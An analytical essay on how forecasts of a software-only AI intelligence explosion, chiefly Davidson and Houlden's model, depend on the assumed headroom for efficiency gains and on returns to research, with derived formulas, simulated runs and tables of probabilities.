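# How much software-only AI takeoff forecasts depend on the assumed room for efficiency gains

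## The forecasts, and the two unknowns they depend on

A software intelligence explosion, which some writers call a software-only takeoff, is a period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computing hardware stays the same. "Software" here means every source of progress apart from more computing power, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools that developers build around a model. As the software improves, the AI systems become better researchers and improve it faster. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats this loop as the classic version of a broader idea, that progress might accelerate once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems.

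However well the loop works, it must eventually stop, because a fixed set of chips performs a fixed number of operations per second and any program can get only so much thinking out of them. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the example of a basic calculator, which will never match a top human expert whatever code it runs. They use the term "effective limit" for the level beyond which software cannot improve. The distance to that limit is the headroom, which researchers measure in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Six OOMs of headroom would let software become a million times as efficient as it was at the start.

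The two big unknowns in these forecasts are the headroom for efficiency gains and the returns to further research effort. People tend to find the easy improvements early, so each further gain takes more work. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because better software adds research effort faster than gains get harder to find, and slows if r is below 1.

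### The main model

Davidson and Houlden published their simulation in August 2025 through Forethought, a research organisation. It starts when an AI company deploys ASARA, their term for AI that can fully automate AI research. For concreteness, they define this as AI that can replace each of the company's human researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

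From that point, software progress has two inputs, research labour and computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden hold the computing power constant and let labour grow in proportion to the quality of the software. Better AI therefore supplies more research labour, which produces better AI. They also assume that nobody pauses to check safety, weigh legal risk or understand what the systems have done.

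Holding the chips fixed constrains the simulated researchers. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research labour and compute are each worth little without the other, because ideas have to be tested and chips are useful only if someone thinks of experiments to run on them. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of software progress to labour and half to experiments, and they let extra labour partly make up for scarce experiments. Under different assumptions about that relationship, the explosion can disappear altogether. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie algorithmic progress to investment in compute in a way that rules out a software-only explosion, so no amount of headroom could produce one in their model.

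Data is another weakness in the forecasts. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Automated researchers will not find another internet's worth of data to train on. When a commenter raised this problem in the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson agreed that the treatment of data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He thought AI systems might make up for it by producing training material for the skills that most needed work.

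No company had announced anything like ASARA by late 2026, but AI was already doing parts of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged but still had large gaps in their judgement about which goals to pursue.

### What counts as a year of progress

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of progress, where one year means the overall AI progress made in a calendar year at the pace of about 2020 to 2024. They connect this unit with headroom through effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Effective compute for training AI had been growing about tenfold a year, so they equate one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute with one year of progress. They note that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to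 ChatGPT, and another three to get from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

They also assume that half of that progress came from software and half from hardware. In the simulation, all progress has to come from software, so "three years of progress in one year" means that software improves as much in one year as it would have in six years at the old pace. Headroom of 11 OOMs equals 11 years of overall progress, or 22 years of software progress, at that pace.

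The assumption that software supplied half of past progress may be too low. A tenfold yearly gain split evenly would be about 3.2-fold from each source, but Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the gain from software alone at about sixfold a year. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. A larger share for software would raise the reported totals even if the simulated software progress stayed the same. If software supplied two-thirds of past progress, the same six years of software progress would count as four years of overall progress instead of three.

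The unit doesn't change when actual progress speeds up, as it seems to have done. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts that share below half, arguing that a company with faster researchers would also buy them more compute for experiments. Under either estimate, Anthropic's researchers did not have a fixed stock of chips, so the doubling is poor evidence about what software could do alone.

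### The four inputs

Besides r and headroom, the simulation needs an initial speed-up, f, and a parallel-labour exponent, p. Davidson and Houlden give each of these four parameters a range of values.

| Input | Meaning | Low | Median | High | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (f) | How many times faster software progress becomes when ASARA arrives | 2 | 8 | 32 | Log-uniform |
| Returns parameter (r) | Doublings of software per doubling of cumulative research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform |
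| Headroom | OOMs of efficiency left between ASARA and the effective limit | 6 | 11 | 16 | Uniform |
| Parallel-labour exponent (p) | Doublings of the pace of progress per doubling of labour working in parallel | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform |

A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for each input at random, simulates the takeoff, and repeats this many times to get a probability for each outcome. A uniform draw gives equal chances to ranges of equal width, so headroom is as likely to fall between 6 and 8 OOMs as between 14 and 16. A log-uniform draw gives equal chances to equal ratios, so f is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. Because an OOM is already a logarithm, the uniform draw for headroom is log-uniform in raw efficiency, where the range runs from a millionfold improvement to one of ten million billion. The main result is a probability of about 60 per cent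 that the explosion packs at least three years of progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that it packs in at least ten.

The median f is only 8, even though the workforce has grown 30-fold and thinks 30 times as fast, because the extra researchers share the same chips and partly duplicate each other's work. Surveys of AI researchers gave speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower value because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives. In their model, doubling f makes everything happen twice as fast.

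The value of r has a longer derivation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual method, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Epoch AI got about 1.4 for image-recognition software. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8, because efficient training also yields more capable models, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments will stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers will no longer get new scales of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because returns will have worsened by the time ASARA arrives. Several of these adjustments are far larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, and only about 58 per cent of draws from the final range are above the threshold.

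The last of those steps makes the estimate of r depend on the assumed headroom. To estimate how much returns will have worsened, Davidson and Houlden assume about 10 OOMs of headroom, with r falling evenly to zero as that headroom is used up. Three OOMs of progress by 2030 then lower r by about 0.5. With only 6 OOMs of headroom, the same calculation lowers r by 0.85, which brings the median below 1. So anyone who follows their method but assumes less headroom should also expect a lower r.

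Estimates of r may also be too high because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Years of growing compute have therefore increased the measured gains from algorithms, and that growth would stop in a software-only explosion. Davidson accepts the objection but guesses that the correction is small, given how companies probably measure their gains, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

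The exponent p accounts for crowding, meaning that each extra researcher working in parallel adds less because some steps have to be done in sequence. At the median of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel raises the pace of progress by about 23 per cent. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, while p affects how sharply it speeds up or slows down.

The range for headroom comes from a comparison with the human brain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 operations and suppose that training ASARA takes 10^28. They widen this gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to a range of 2 to 6. They then list ways that AI could learn more efficiently than a person. The brain sees very little data for its size, and correcting that might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Much of what people learn is irrelevant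 to their work, teaching material could be far better, and evolution was limited to slow, local connections. Multiplying the guesses for these gains gives 4 to 14 OOMs beyond human learning, which they cut to between 4 and 10 because the top of the range looked extreme and some gains might overlap. Adding the gains up to and beyond human efficiency gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs. Davidson calls the estimates for the limit especially speculative, and critics have asked why the range should not be much wider.

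### Whether, how fast and how far

People arguing about takeoff often conflate whether progress will accelerate, how fast it will get, and how far it will go before it stops. In this model, knowing the answer to one of these questions may not help answer the others.

Suppose that f is 32 and r is 0.8. Software progress jumps to 32 times its old pace on the day the company deploys ASARA, which amounts to 16 years of overall progress per year, and it slows down from then on. Now suppose that r is 1.5 but only one OOM of headroom remains. Progress accelerates at first, but the whole episode adds no more than one year's worth of progress. Knowing that r is above 1 therefore tells us very little about how much progress will follow.

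Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as doubting that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. That doubt is about how far the process goes, so finding a high r at the start would not refute it. Some of the standard forecasts also involve both speed and distance. For example, ten years of progress in one year requires a very high pace and at least ten OOMs of headroom.

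### Kinds of sensitivity test

A sensitivity test reruns a forecast with something changed to see how much the result changes. The Davidson–Houlden model is easy to test this way. Davidson describes it as "literally four lines of code", and an online tool lets anyone change the inputs.

The simplest test changes one input and holds the others fixed. Davidson and Houlden plot single simulated runs with headroom of 7, 10.5 and 14 OOMs, and others with r at 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4. A test can also change an input's range instead of a single value. After a commenter found an addition error in the headroom range, Davidson reran the whole Monte Carlo simulation with the upper bound for gains beyond human learning raised from 10 OOMs to 16, as he reports in the LessWrong discussion. These tests are easy to interpret, but their results can depend on the values of the other inputs. For example, extra headroom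 has little effect when r starts low and progress fades long before it nears the limit.

Removing an assumption is a deeper change, because it alters the structure of the model. One could delete the ceiling, for instance. The standard growth model that Davidson and Houlden started from has no ceiling, and when r is above 1 its software becomes infinitely good in a finite time. They did not publish that as a forecast, but they tried two other structural changes. In one, faster progress forces developers to spend some of their software gains on shortening training runs, and the headline probabilities moved by no more than two percentage points. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over the years before ASARA, and the probability of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17 to 32 per cent.

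Because the gradual version starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden also raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median headroom from 11 OOMs to 14. Davidson later explained that the gradual start would give a slower takeoff if the inputs were unchanged, so the new inputs more than account for the jump. The published figures do not show how much of the jump came from headroom and how much from r.

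One way to answer that sort of question is to divide the variance among the inputs. Variance measures how widely the results of a Monte Carlo run spread, and an input's first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance that would vanish, on average, if one knew that input exactly. An index of 0.4 for r would mean that learning the true r removes 40 per cent of the variance on average. The indices usually add up to less than 1, because some of the variance comes from combinations of inputs, such as high returns together with a distant limit.

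A Sobol index depends on the input ranges the forecasters chose as well as on the model. An input with a narrow range will get a small share of the variance, however strongly the simulation responds to it. Widening the range for headroom would normally raise its share, even if the code stayed the same. Each index also applies to only one output, so an input can account for most of the spread in how far software gets but very little of the spread in how fast it is improving after three months.

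## How headroom changes the peak speed, duration and final size of one simulated run

A single simulated run has no randomness, so the values of f, r, p and the headroom determine the whole takeoff through a rule for how long each doubling of software takes. This rule is why extra headroom changes some runs greatly and barely affects others.

### From one doubling to the next

Davidson and Houlden start with a standard growth model from economics. In their version, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β), where S is the level of software. The product λα measures how much research speeds up because better software supplies more labour. It multiplies labour's share of the contribution to progress (α) by a penalty for crowding (λ). β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Growth speeds up if λα is larger than β.

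It follows that each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β − λα). Davidson and Houlden rewrite this using p = λα and r = λα/β, because the available evidence is mostly about r:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The median inputs correspond to α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give p = 0.3 and r = 1.2. Each doubling then takes 3.4 per cent less time than the one before. The reduction is 11 per cent if r is 2.4, but if r is 0.6, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before.

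This rule alone would let progress continue forever, so a second rule adds a ceiling. If the ceiling is N doublings away and r starts at r₀, each doubling lowers r by r₀/N, so r reaches zero after N doublings and software stops improving. Davidson and Houlden warn that this assumption of a steady fall "could easily be very wrong in either direction".

The median run has an f of 8 and 11 OOMs of headroom. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The second takes 11.0 days and the third 10.7. The fastest comes after about 15 doublings and takes 8.6 days. Halfway to the ceiling, r has fallen to 0.6 and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. Nine-tenths of the way there, r is 0.12 and each doubling takes 4.6 times as long as the last.

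### How many doublings fit in the headroom

In the simulation, 11 OOMs of headroom allow 88 doublings of software, because they stand for 22 years of progress at the old pace of four doublings a year. Converting 11 OOMs directly would give only about 36 doublings, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings.

Most of the difference comes from what counts as a doubling. Davidson and Houlden measure software by its value as research labour, so software has doubled when the improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers in parallel. Each doubling of training efficiency counts as about two doublings of software, so a six-month doubling time for training efficiency becomes a three-month doubling time for software. The rest of the difference comes from rounding a year of progress, a tenfold increase in effective compute, up to four doublings, which is a 16-fold increase. Each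 of those four counts as two doublings of software, which makes eight per year of progress.

Only this conversion fits the published results. About 18 per cent of the simulated runs produce ten years of overall progress within a single year, and ten years of progress takes 80 doublings of software at the assumed rates. If each OOM of headroom allowed just four doublings, the maximum of 16 OOMs would allow only 64, and no run could produce ten years of progress.

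Someone who thinks that training could become a million times as efficient should enter 6 as their estimate of the headroom, but the model converts this to 48 doublings of useful research labour, not 20.

### Peak speed

Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1. Because r falls by the same amount with each OOM of software progress, this happens after software has used up a share 1 − 1/r₀ of the headroom, where r₀ is the starting value of r. The share is 17 per cent if r starts at 1.2, 58 per cent at 2.4 and 72 per cent at 3.6. Raising the headroom from 6 to 16 OOMs therefore lengthens the accelerating stretch from 1 OOM to 2.7 if r starts at 1.2, and from 3.5 OOMs to 9.3 if r starts at 2.4.

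To find the peak pace, one has to add up the acceleration along that stretch. Each doubling multiplies the pace by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)). If x is the share of headroom already used, then r = r₀(1 − x). Treating the doublings as a continuous flow turns the sum into an integral:

log₂(peak pace ÷ starting pace) = pN × ∫ [1 − 1/(r₀(1 − x))] dx, from x = 0 to x = 1 − 1/r₀

Solving it gives:

peak pace ÷ starting pace = 2^(pNh), where h = 1 − (1 + ln r₀)/r₀

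This formula is an approximation derived from the recursion and does not appear in Davidson and Houlden's work. Stepping through the doublings one at a time gives peaks about 2 to 8 per cent higher. The table uses the formula with p = 0.3 and eight doublings per OOM. Its last three columns show the peak as a multiple of the pace just after the company deploys ASARA.

| Starting r | h | Peak with 6 OOMs | Peak with 11 OOMs | Peak with 16 OOMs |
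|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.015 | 1.16 | 1.31 | 1.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.219 | 8.9 | 55 | 340 |
| 3.6 | 0.366 | 39 | 820 | 17,000 |

Increasing the headroom from 6 to 16 OOMs raises the peak pace by 28 per cent when r starts at 1.2, and 38-fold when r starts at 2.4. The effect is smaller at 1.2 because the headroom is multiplied by h in the exponent, and h is close to zero when r starts only slightly above 1. If r starts below 1, the pace is highest on the first day and the headroom has no effect on the peak.

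Davidson and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion will be bigger and faster if the limits are further away, and they put the headroom for software at about 13 OOMs. More headroom also raises the peak speed in the formula, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the starting value of r. Moving from 11 to 13 OOMs raises the peak from 1.31 to 1.38 times the starting pace when r starts at 1.2, and from 55 to 113 times when r starts at 2.4.

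Headroom and the parallel-labour exponent, p, enter the formula only as a product, so doubling p raises the peak as much as doubling the headroom. The assumed range for p spans a factor of four, while the range for headroom spans a factor of 2.7. With a starting r of 2.4 and 11 OOMs of headroom, raising p from the bottom to the top of its range raises the peak from 7 to about 3,000 times the starting pace. Anyone forecasting peak speed therefore has at least as much reason to study crowding among researchers as to study the limits of software.

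The peak also depends heavily on how one counts doublings. At 3.3 doublings per OOM, increasing the headroom from 6 to 16 OOMs would raise the peak from 1.06 to 1.18 times the starting pace if r starts at 1.2, and from 2.5 to 11 times if r starts at 2.4. The pattern is the same, but the very high peaks disappear.

These peak speeds are hard to take literally. With r starting at 2.4 and 16 OOMs of headroom, software would double in under an hour at the fastest point, which is far too little time to train a new model. Davidson and Houlden's variant with shorter training runs partly addresses this problem. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every five doublings of software, in the variant it doubles after every six, because developers use the extra doubling to halve the training time. With a starting r of 2.4 and 11 OOMs of headroom, this change lowers the peak from 55 times the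 starting pace to about 34, which is still faster than anyone could plausibly train and test new models.

### Duration

How long a takeoff lasts depends on which endpoint one uses. The endpoint could be when progress reaches its peak pace, when overall progress falls back to the recent rate of one year of progress per year, or when software reaches the ceiling. Extra headroom affects these three durations very differently.

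Davidson and Houlden chart software progress over four years for headroom of 7, 10.5 and 14 years. With more headroom, software accelerates for longer and levels off higher. In their chart for different values of r, progress grows explosively when r is 2.4, accelerates moderately when r is 1.2, and slows from the start when r is 0.6.

The charts vary headroom and r one at a time, so they don't show how the two interact. The table below combines all three headrooms from the charts with two of the values of r. Its results come from stepping through the recursion with f = 8 and p = 0.3.

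| Starting r | Headroom (years of progress) | Peak ÷ starting pace | Months to peak | Months above the recent overall pace | Years of progress after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 19 | 6.5 |
| 1.2 | 14 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 23 | 7.8 |
| 2.4 | 7 | 14 | 3.6 | 6 | 6.9 |
| 2.4 | 10.5 | 48 | 3.6 | 6 | 10.1 |
| 2.4 | 14 | 170 | 3.5 | 6 | 13.2 |

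When r starts at 1.2, more headroom makes the takeoff longer. Doubling the headroom from 7 to 14 years delays the peak by two and a half months and keeps progress above the recent pace for eight more months. The pace hardly changes during the accelerating phase, so the phase takes more time when it covers more progress.

With r starting at 2.4, doubling the headroom adds almost no time. If r stayed at 2.4 throughout, each doubling would take 0.886 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take only 8.75 times as long as the first, or about 100 days. The first ten would account for 70 per cent of that time. The first 24, which amount to three years of progress, would account for 95 per cent, leaving less than a week for all the later doublings together.

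In the actual runs, r falls, so progress eventually slows, but the early doublings still take most of the time. In all three runs where r starts at 2.4, software covers 90 per cent of the headroom in about five months. With 14 years of headroom, software goes from 3 years of progress to 12 in roughly 20 days. More headroom makes the peak come very slightly earlier, because r falls more slowly and each early doubling is a little quicker.

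The length of these fast runs depends more on f and p than on the headroom. If r again stays at 2.4, raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 would shorten the run from 100 days to 53, and lowering p to 0.15 would lengthen it to 194. With p at 0.3, raising f from 8 to 32 would shorten the run from 100 days to 25.

More headroom greatly lengthens the time a run takes to reach the ceiling. As r approaches zero, 1/r grows without limit, and the last few doublings become extremely slow. With r starting at 2.4, the last doubling takes about 16 years with 7 years of headroom, about 5,000 years with 10.5, and about 4 million years with 14. If r fell continuously instead of in steps, none of these runs would ever reach the ceiling.

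These figures are not useful for predicting the future of AI, because they come from applying the rule that lowers r in equal steps where r is almost zero. The time to the ceiling is therefore a poor measure of how long an explosion lasts. The time spent above the recent pace is a better measure, but it is still sensitive to the starting speed. With f at 2, the lowest value in the assumed range, software progress at the start only just matches the old pace of software and hardware combined. If r also starts below 1, the run never exceeds the recent pace.

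### Final size

The model is built so that, given unlimited time, the final size of the explosion equals the headroom for any positive starting r, because r reaches zero only when software reaches the ceiling. Over any period people care about, a run can fall far short. With r starting at 1.2 and 10.5 years of headroom, software has made 6.5 years of progress after four calendar years and only 7.1 after ten. Someone who mistook the flat part of that curve for the ceiling would underestimate the headroom by about a third.

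How much headroom affects progress in the first year depends on returns. These runs again use f = 8 and p = 0.3.

| Starting r | Headroom of 7 years | Headroom of 10.5 years | Headroom of 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 2.4 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 13.0 |

Seven extra years of headroom add less than a tenth of a year of progress when r starts at 0.6, and 1.3 years when it starts at 1.2. When r starts at 2.4, they add 6.2 years, nearly all of the extra headroom.

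Davidson and Houlden also plot how r itself changes during a run. It drops rapidly to zero when it starts at 2.4, declines gradually from 1.2, and barely moves from 0.6. A run that starts with high returns uses up its headroom quickly, so its returns soon fall. A more distant ceiling keeps them high for longer, which is why the bottom row of the table changes so much with headroom.

In the middle row, r starts at 1.2, and the simulation with 14 years of headroom produces less than five years of progress in a year. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the doubling times would again add up to a finite total, and software would become infinitely good in about 11 months. But when r starts so close to 1, even a small fall is enough to end the acceleration. To get ten years of progress in the first year from these median returns, the simulation would need more than 70 OOMs of headroom, which is far beyond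 the top of the assumed range, so no realistic change to the headroom alone would turn the median run into one of the extreme ones.

To illustrate these amounts of progress, Davidson and Houlden cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the effects of a million-fold increase in effective compute, or about six years of progress. Greenblatt thinks it might allow a thousand times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. An AI company could go from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. Each would surpass a top human expert in ability by about three times as much as a top expert surpasses a median one.

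Headroom has little effect on the early months of the median run, but a large effect on when it reaches six years of progress. With r starting at 1.2, software makes its first three years of progress in 8.5 months if the headroom is 7 years, and in 7 months if it is 14. It reaches six years of progress after 17 months with 14 years of headroom and after 30 months with 10.5. With 7 years of headroom it takes more than a century, because r is almost zero that close to the ceiling.

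## How headroom changes the odds of three or ten years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden calculate their probabilities by counting how many runs of the Monte Carlo simulation produce at least three, or at least ten, years of overall AI progress in one year.

A run passes if any 12-month stretch contains enough progress, even if that stretch doesn't begin on the day the company deploys ASARA. If r starts above 1, the fastest year may begin later, especially when f is low and the run is slow to accelerate.

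### The baseline odds

In the main simulation, 57 per cent of runs produce at least three years of progress within one year, and 18 per cent produce at least ten.

Davidson and Houlden also report odds of 41 per cent for three years of progress in four months, and 12 per cent for ten years. The shorter window triples the average pace that a run needs, but two-thirds of the runs that make ten years of progress in a year also make it in four months. Those runs have high returns, and most of their progress comes in a short burst. At a constant pace, ten years of progress in four months would require software to improve 60 times as fast as it used to. Since f is at most 32, every run that makes this much progress must accelerate after ASARA arrives.

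The percentages are rough. When Davidson and Houlden reran the baseline to compare it with variants of the model, they got 56 and 17 per cent instead of 57 and 18. They advise taking at most one significant figure seriously, so they give their headline results as "about 60" and "about 20" per cent. They also point out that the model assumes smooth trends. It leaves out the chance that current methods stop working soon after ASARA and the chance that superhuman AI finds a completely new approach, so it probably underestimates the odds of very small and very large takeoffs.

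They estimate a roughly 20 per cent chance that the takeoff would be faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI development. By their conversion, that forecast equals about ten years of progress in 13 months.

Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times as fast as before without a major paradigm shift. This conclusion comes almost entirely from the headroom they assume. Thirty years of progress takes 30 OOMs of headroom, and their range ends at 16, so the simulated probability is zero whatever the values of f, r and p. They state the 30-OOM requirement, but a reader who saw only the chart of probabilities might think that the outcome was unlikely rather than impossible in the simulation.

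### The published re-runs

Davidson and others have since rerun the simulation with different assumptions. Davidson raised the upper bound on gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 OOMs. Including the 2 to 6 OOMs that separate ASARA from human learning, this widens the range for total headroom from 6–16 OOMs to 6–22. The researcher Lukas Finnveden tried three other changes, one at a time: removing the ceiling, starting r at 3.6 in every run, and keeping r constant until software hits the ceiling. The last two rows of the table show the variants that Davidson and Houlden published with the original model, and the matching baseline results are in brackets.

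| Version of the simulation | 3 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 1 year | 10 years in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, headroom of 6 to 16 OOMs | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| Headroom of 6 to 22 OOMs | Little change | Little change | Up about 10 points | Up about 10 points |
| No ceiling | 62–67% | – | About 60% | – |
| r starts at 3.6 in every run | – | – | About 60% | About 60% |
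| r constant until the ceiling | – | – | 33% | – |
| Training runs shorten as progress speeds up | 57% (56%) | 41% (41%) | 19% (17%) | 14% (12%) |
| AI speeds up research gradually before ASARA | 59% (56%) | 48% (41%) | 32% (17%) | 24% (12%) |

Davidson roughly estimated that the wider range raises the ten-year odds by about 10 points, from a baseline of about 15 per cent, and gave the same estimate for both the one-year and the four-month window. The three-year odds without a ceiling come from Finnveden's estimate that the ceiling lowers them by only 5 to 10 points.

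Davidson's re-run also raised the probability of 15 years of progress within four months from about zero to about 10 per cent.

### Why the three-year odds barely move

Three years of progress needs 3 OOMs of headroom, and every draw in the baseline has at least 6, so no run fails the three-year test by reaching the ceiling. The ceiling can only make three years of progress less likely by lowering r as a run approaches it. After three years of progress, a run with 11 OOMs of headroom has lost only about a quarter of its starting r.

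The odds of three years of progress in one depend mostly on r and f. Finnveden considers the case where r stays at exactly 1, so that software progress neither speeds up nor slows down. Software then has to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of overall progress in one. That happens whenever f is above 6, as it is in about 60 per cent of draws. A run will almost certainly reach three years of progress in one if r is much higher than 1, and almost certainly won't if r is much lower. Finnveden considers r somewhat more important than f, although a high or low f can change the result when r is close to 1.

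Raising the limit on efficiency gains has little effect on whether a run produces three years of progress in one year. The median run already produces more than that in its first year. Many of the runs that fall short have an r well below 1 and slow down long before they approach the limit.

### Why the ten-year odds depend on headroom

Ten years of progress needs at least 10 OOMs of headroom, and many draws have less. The share with less can be calculated directly from the uniform ranges. The published work doesn't include this calculation, but it explains most of the pattern in the re-runs.

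| Range for headroom | Draws with too little room for 3 years | Too little for 10 years | Too little for 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 16 OOMs | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| 6 to 22 OOMs | 0% | 25% | 56% |

With the original range, 40 per cent of draws cannot produce ten years of progress even if r is 3.6 and f is 32. Only 10 per cent have room for 15 years, and those must also be extremely fast to get there within four months, which is why Davidson's baseline probability was about zero. The wider range raises the share of draws with room for 15 years to 44 per cent but does not change the share with room for three years.

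The re-run raised the odds of ten years of progress in one year from Davidson's rough baseline of 15 per cent to about 25. Part of the increase comes from the share of draws with more than 10 OOMs of headroom, which rises from 60 to 75 per cent. That alone would raise the odds to about 19 per cent. The remaining 6 points come from runs with far more headroom than ten years of progress requires. With 20 OOMs instead of 12, r falls more slowly, progress accelerates for longer, and the run makes ten years of progress before it reaches the very slow stretch near the limit.

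Raising the top of the range also raises its midpoint, from 11 OOMs to 14, so Davidson's re-run assumes both more uncertainty about the limit and a higher best guess. Widening the range equally in both directions would also add draws with very little headroom, and the odds of three years of progress in one year would fall.

### The odds at a fixed headroom

Giving every run the same headroom and varying only f, r and p separates these effects. The figures below come from integrating the recursion numerically over the ranges of those three parameters, and could be off by a few points. Averaged over headrooms from 6 to 16 OOMs, they give about a 56 per cent chance of three years of progress in one year and a 17 per cent chance of ten, in line with the published baseline.

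| Headroom in every run | 3 years in 1 year | 10 years in 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 42% | 0% |
| 6 OOMs | 50% | 0% |
| 11 OOMs | 57% | 20% |
| 14 OOMs | 58% | 34% |
| 16 OOMs | 59% | 38% |

In both columns, the odds are zero until the headroom exceeds the amount of progress in question, then rise steeply over the next order of magnitude or two, and then flatten. The range of headroom that Davidson and Houlden chose lies entirely where the three-year odds have flattened, but it includes the whole steep rise in the ten-year odds, which is why the ten-year odds seem so much more sensitive to headroom.

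So whether the three-year odds stay stable depends on the bottom of the range. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM, which would put the three-year odds close to zero. If someone gave their view a 20 per cent chance and otherwise accepted the baseline, the three-year odds would fall from 57 to about 46 per cent, and the ten-year odds from 18 to about 14 per cent. The drop in the three-year odds would be larger than the change Davidson got by adding 6 OOMs to the top of the range.

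If the upper bound on headroom is too low, as some people argue, raising it would therefore mainly change the estimated chance of an extreme takeoff. It would have almost no effect on the chance that AI progress becomes three times as fast as it used to be.

### High returns and a distant limit together

Among the draws with at least 10 orders of magnitude of headroom, only about 30 per cent (18 out of 60) produce ten years of progress in one year, so headroom alone is not enough.

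Finnveden offers a simple explanation for the total. Progress slows near the ceiling, so a run needs some spare room, perhaps 11 OOMs in all. It also needs r to start some way above 1, perhaps at 1.5, so that progress can pick up speed before software improvements lower r too far. Half of the draws have at least 11 OOMs, and about 40 per cent start with r above 1.5. Multiplying these gives 20 per cent, very close to the simulation's result.

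This rule leaves out the initial speed-up, f. Finnveden found that f matters less for the odds of ten years of progress in one year than for the odds of three, though changing it can still move the ten-year odds by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if headroom and r are independent. They are independent in the simulation, which draws each one separately. But the estimate of r depends on the assumed headroom, so if the true headroom is large, r is probably higher too. High r and large headroom would then occur together more often than in the simulation, which would raise the odds of ten years of progress in one year.

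Under Finnveden's rule, if the runs with the most headroom always had the highest r, about 40 per cent of draws would meet both conditions instead of 20 per cent. The real link is surely weaker, since most of the uncertainty about r is unrelated to the limit, so under this rule the correction could raise the share to 40 per cent at most.

Davidson and Houlden discuss a similar objection about r and p. They also draw these two independently, although both depend on how much extra labour speeds up research. They doubt that a more complex sampling procedure would change their results significantly, because they are much more uncertain about the right input values than about how to sample them. That may be true of r and p, but the link between r and headroom matters more for the ten-year odds, because a run needs high values of both to reach ten years of progress in one year.

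### Shorter training runs

In the variant with shorter training runs, the odds of ten years of progress rose slightly, from 17 to 19 per cent within one year and from 12 to 14 per cent within four months, even though the peak speed is lower.

Part of that could be random noise. The variant also makes progress slow down less sharply, because developers can let training runs get longer again when the pace drops. In the original recursion, each doubling takes 2^e times as long as the one before, where e = p(1/r − 1). The variant replaces e with e/(1 + |e|), which is always less than 1, so each doubling takes less than twice as long as the previous one, however close software is to its limit.

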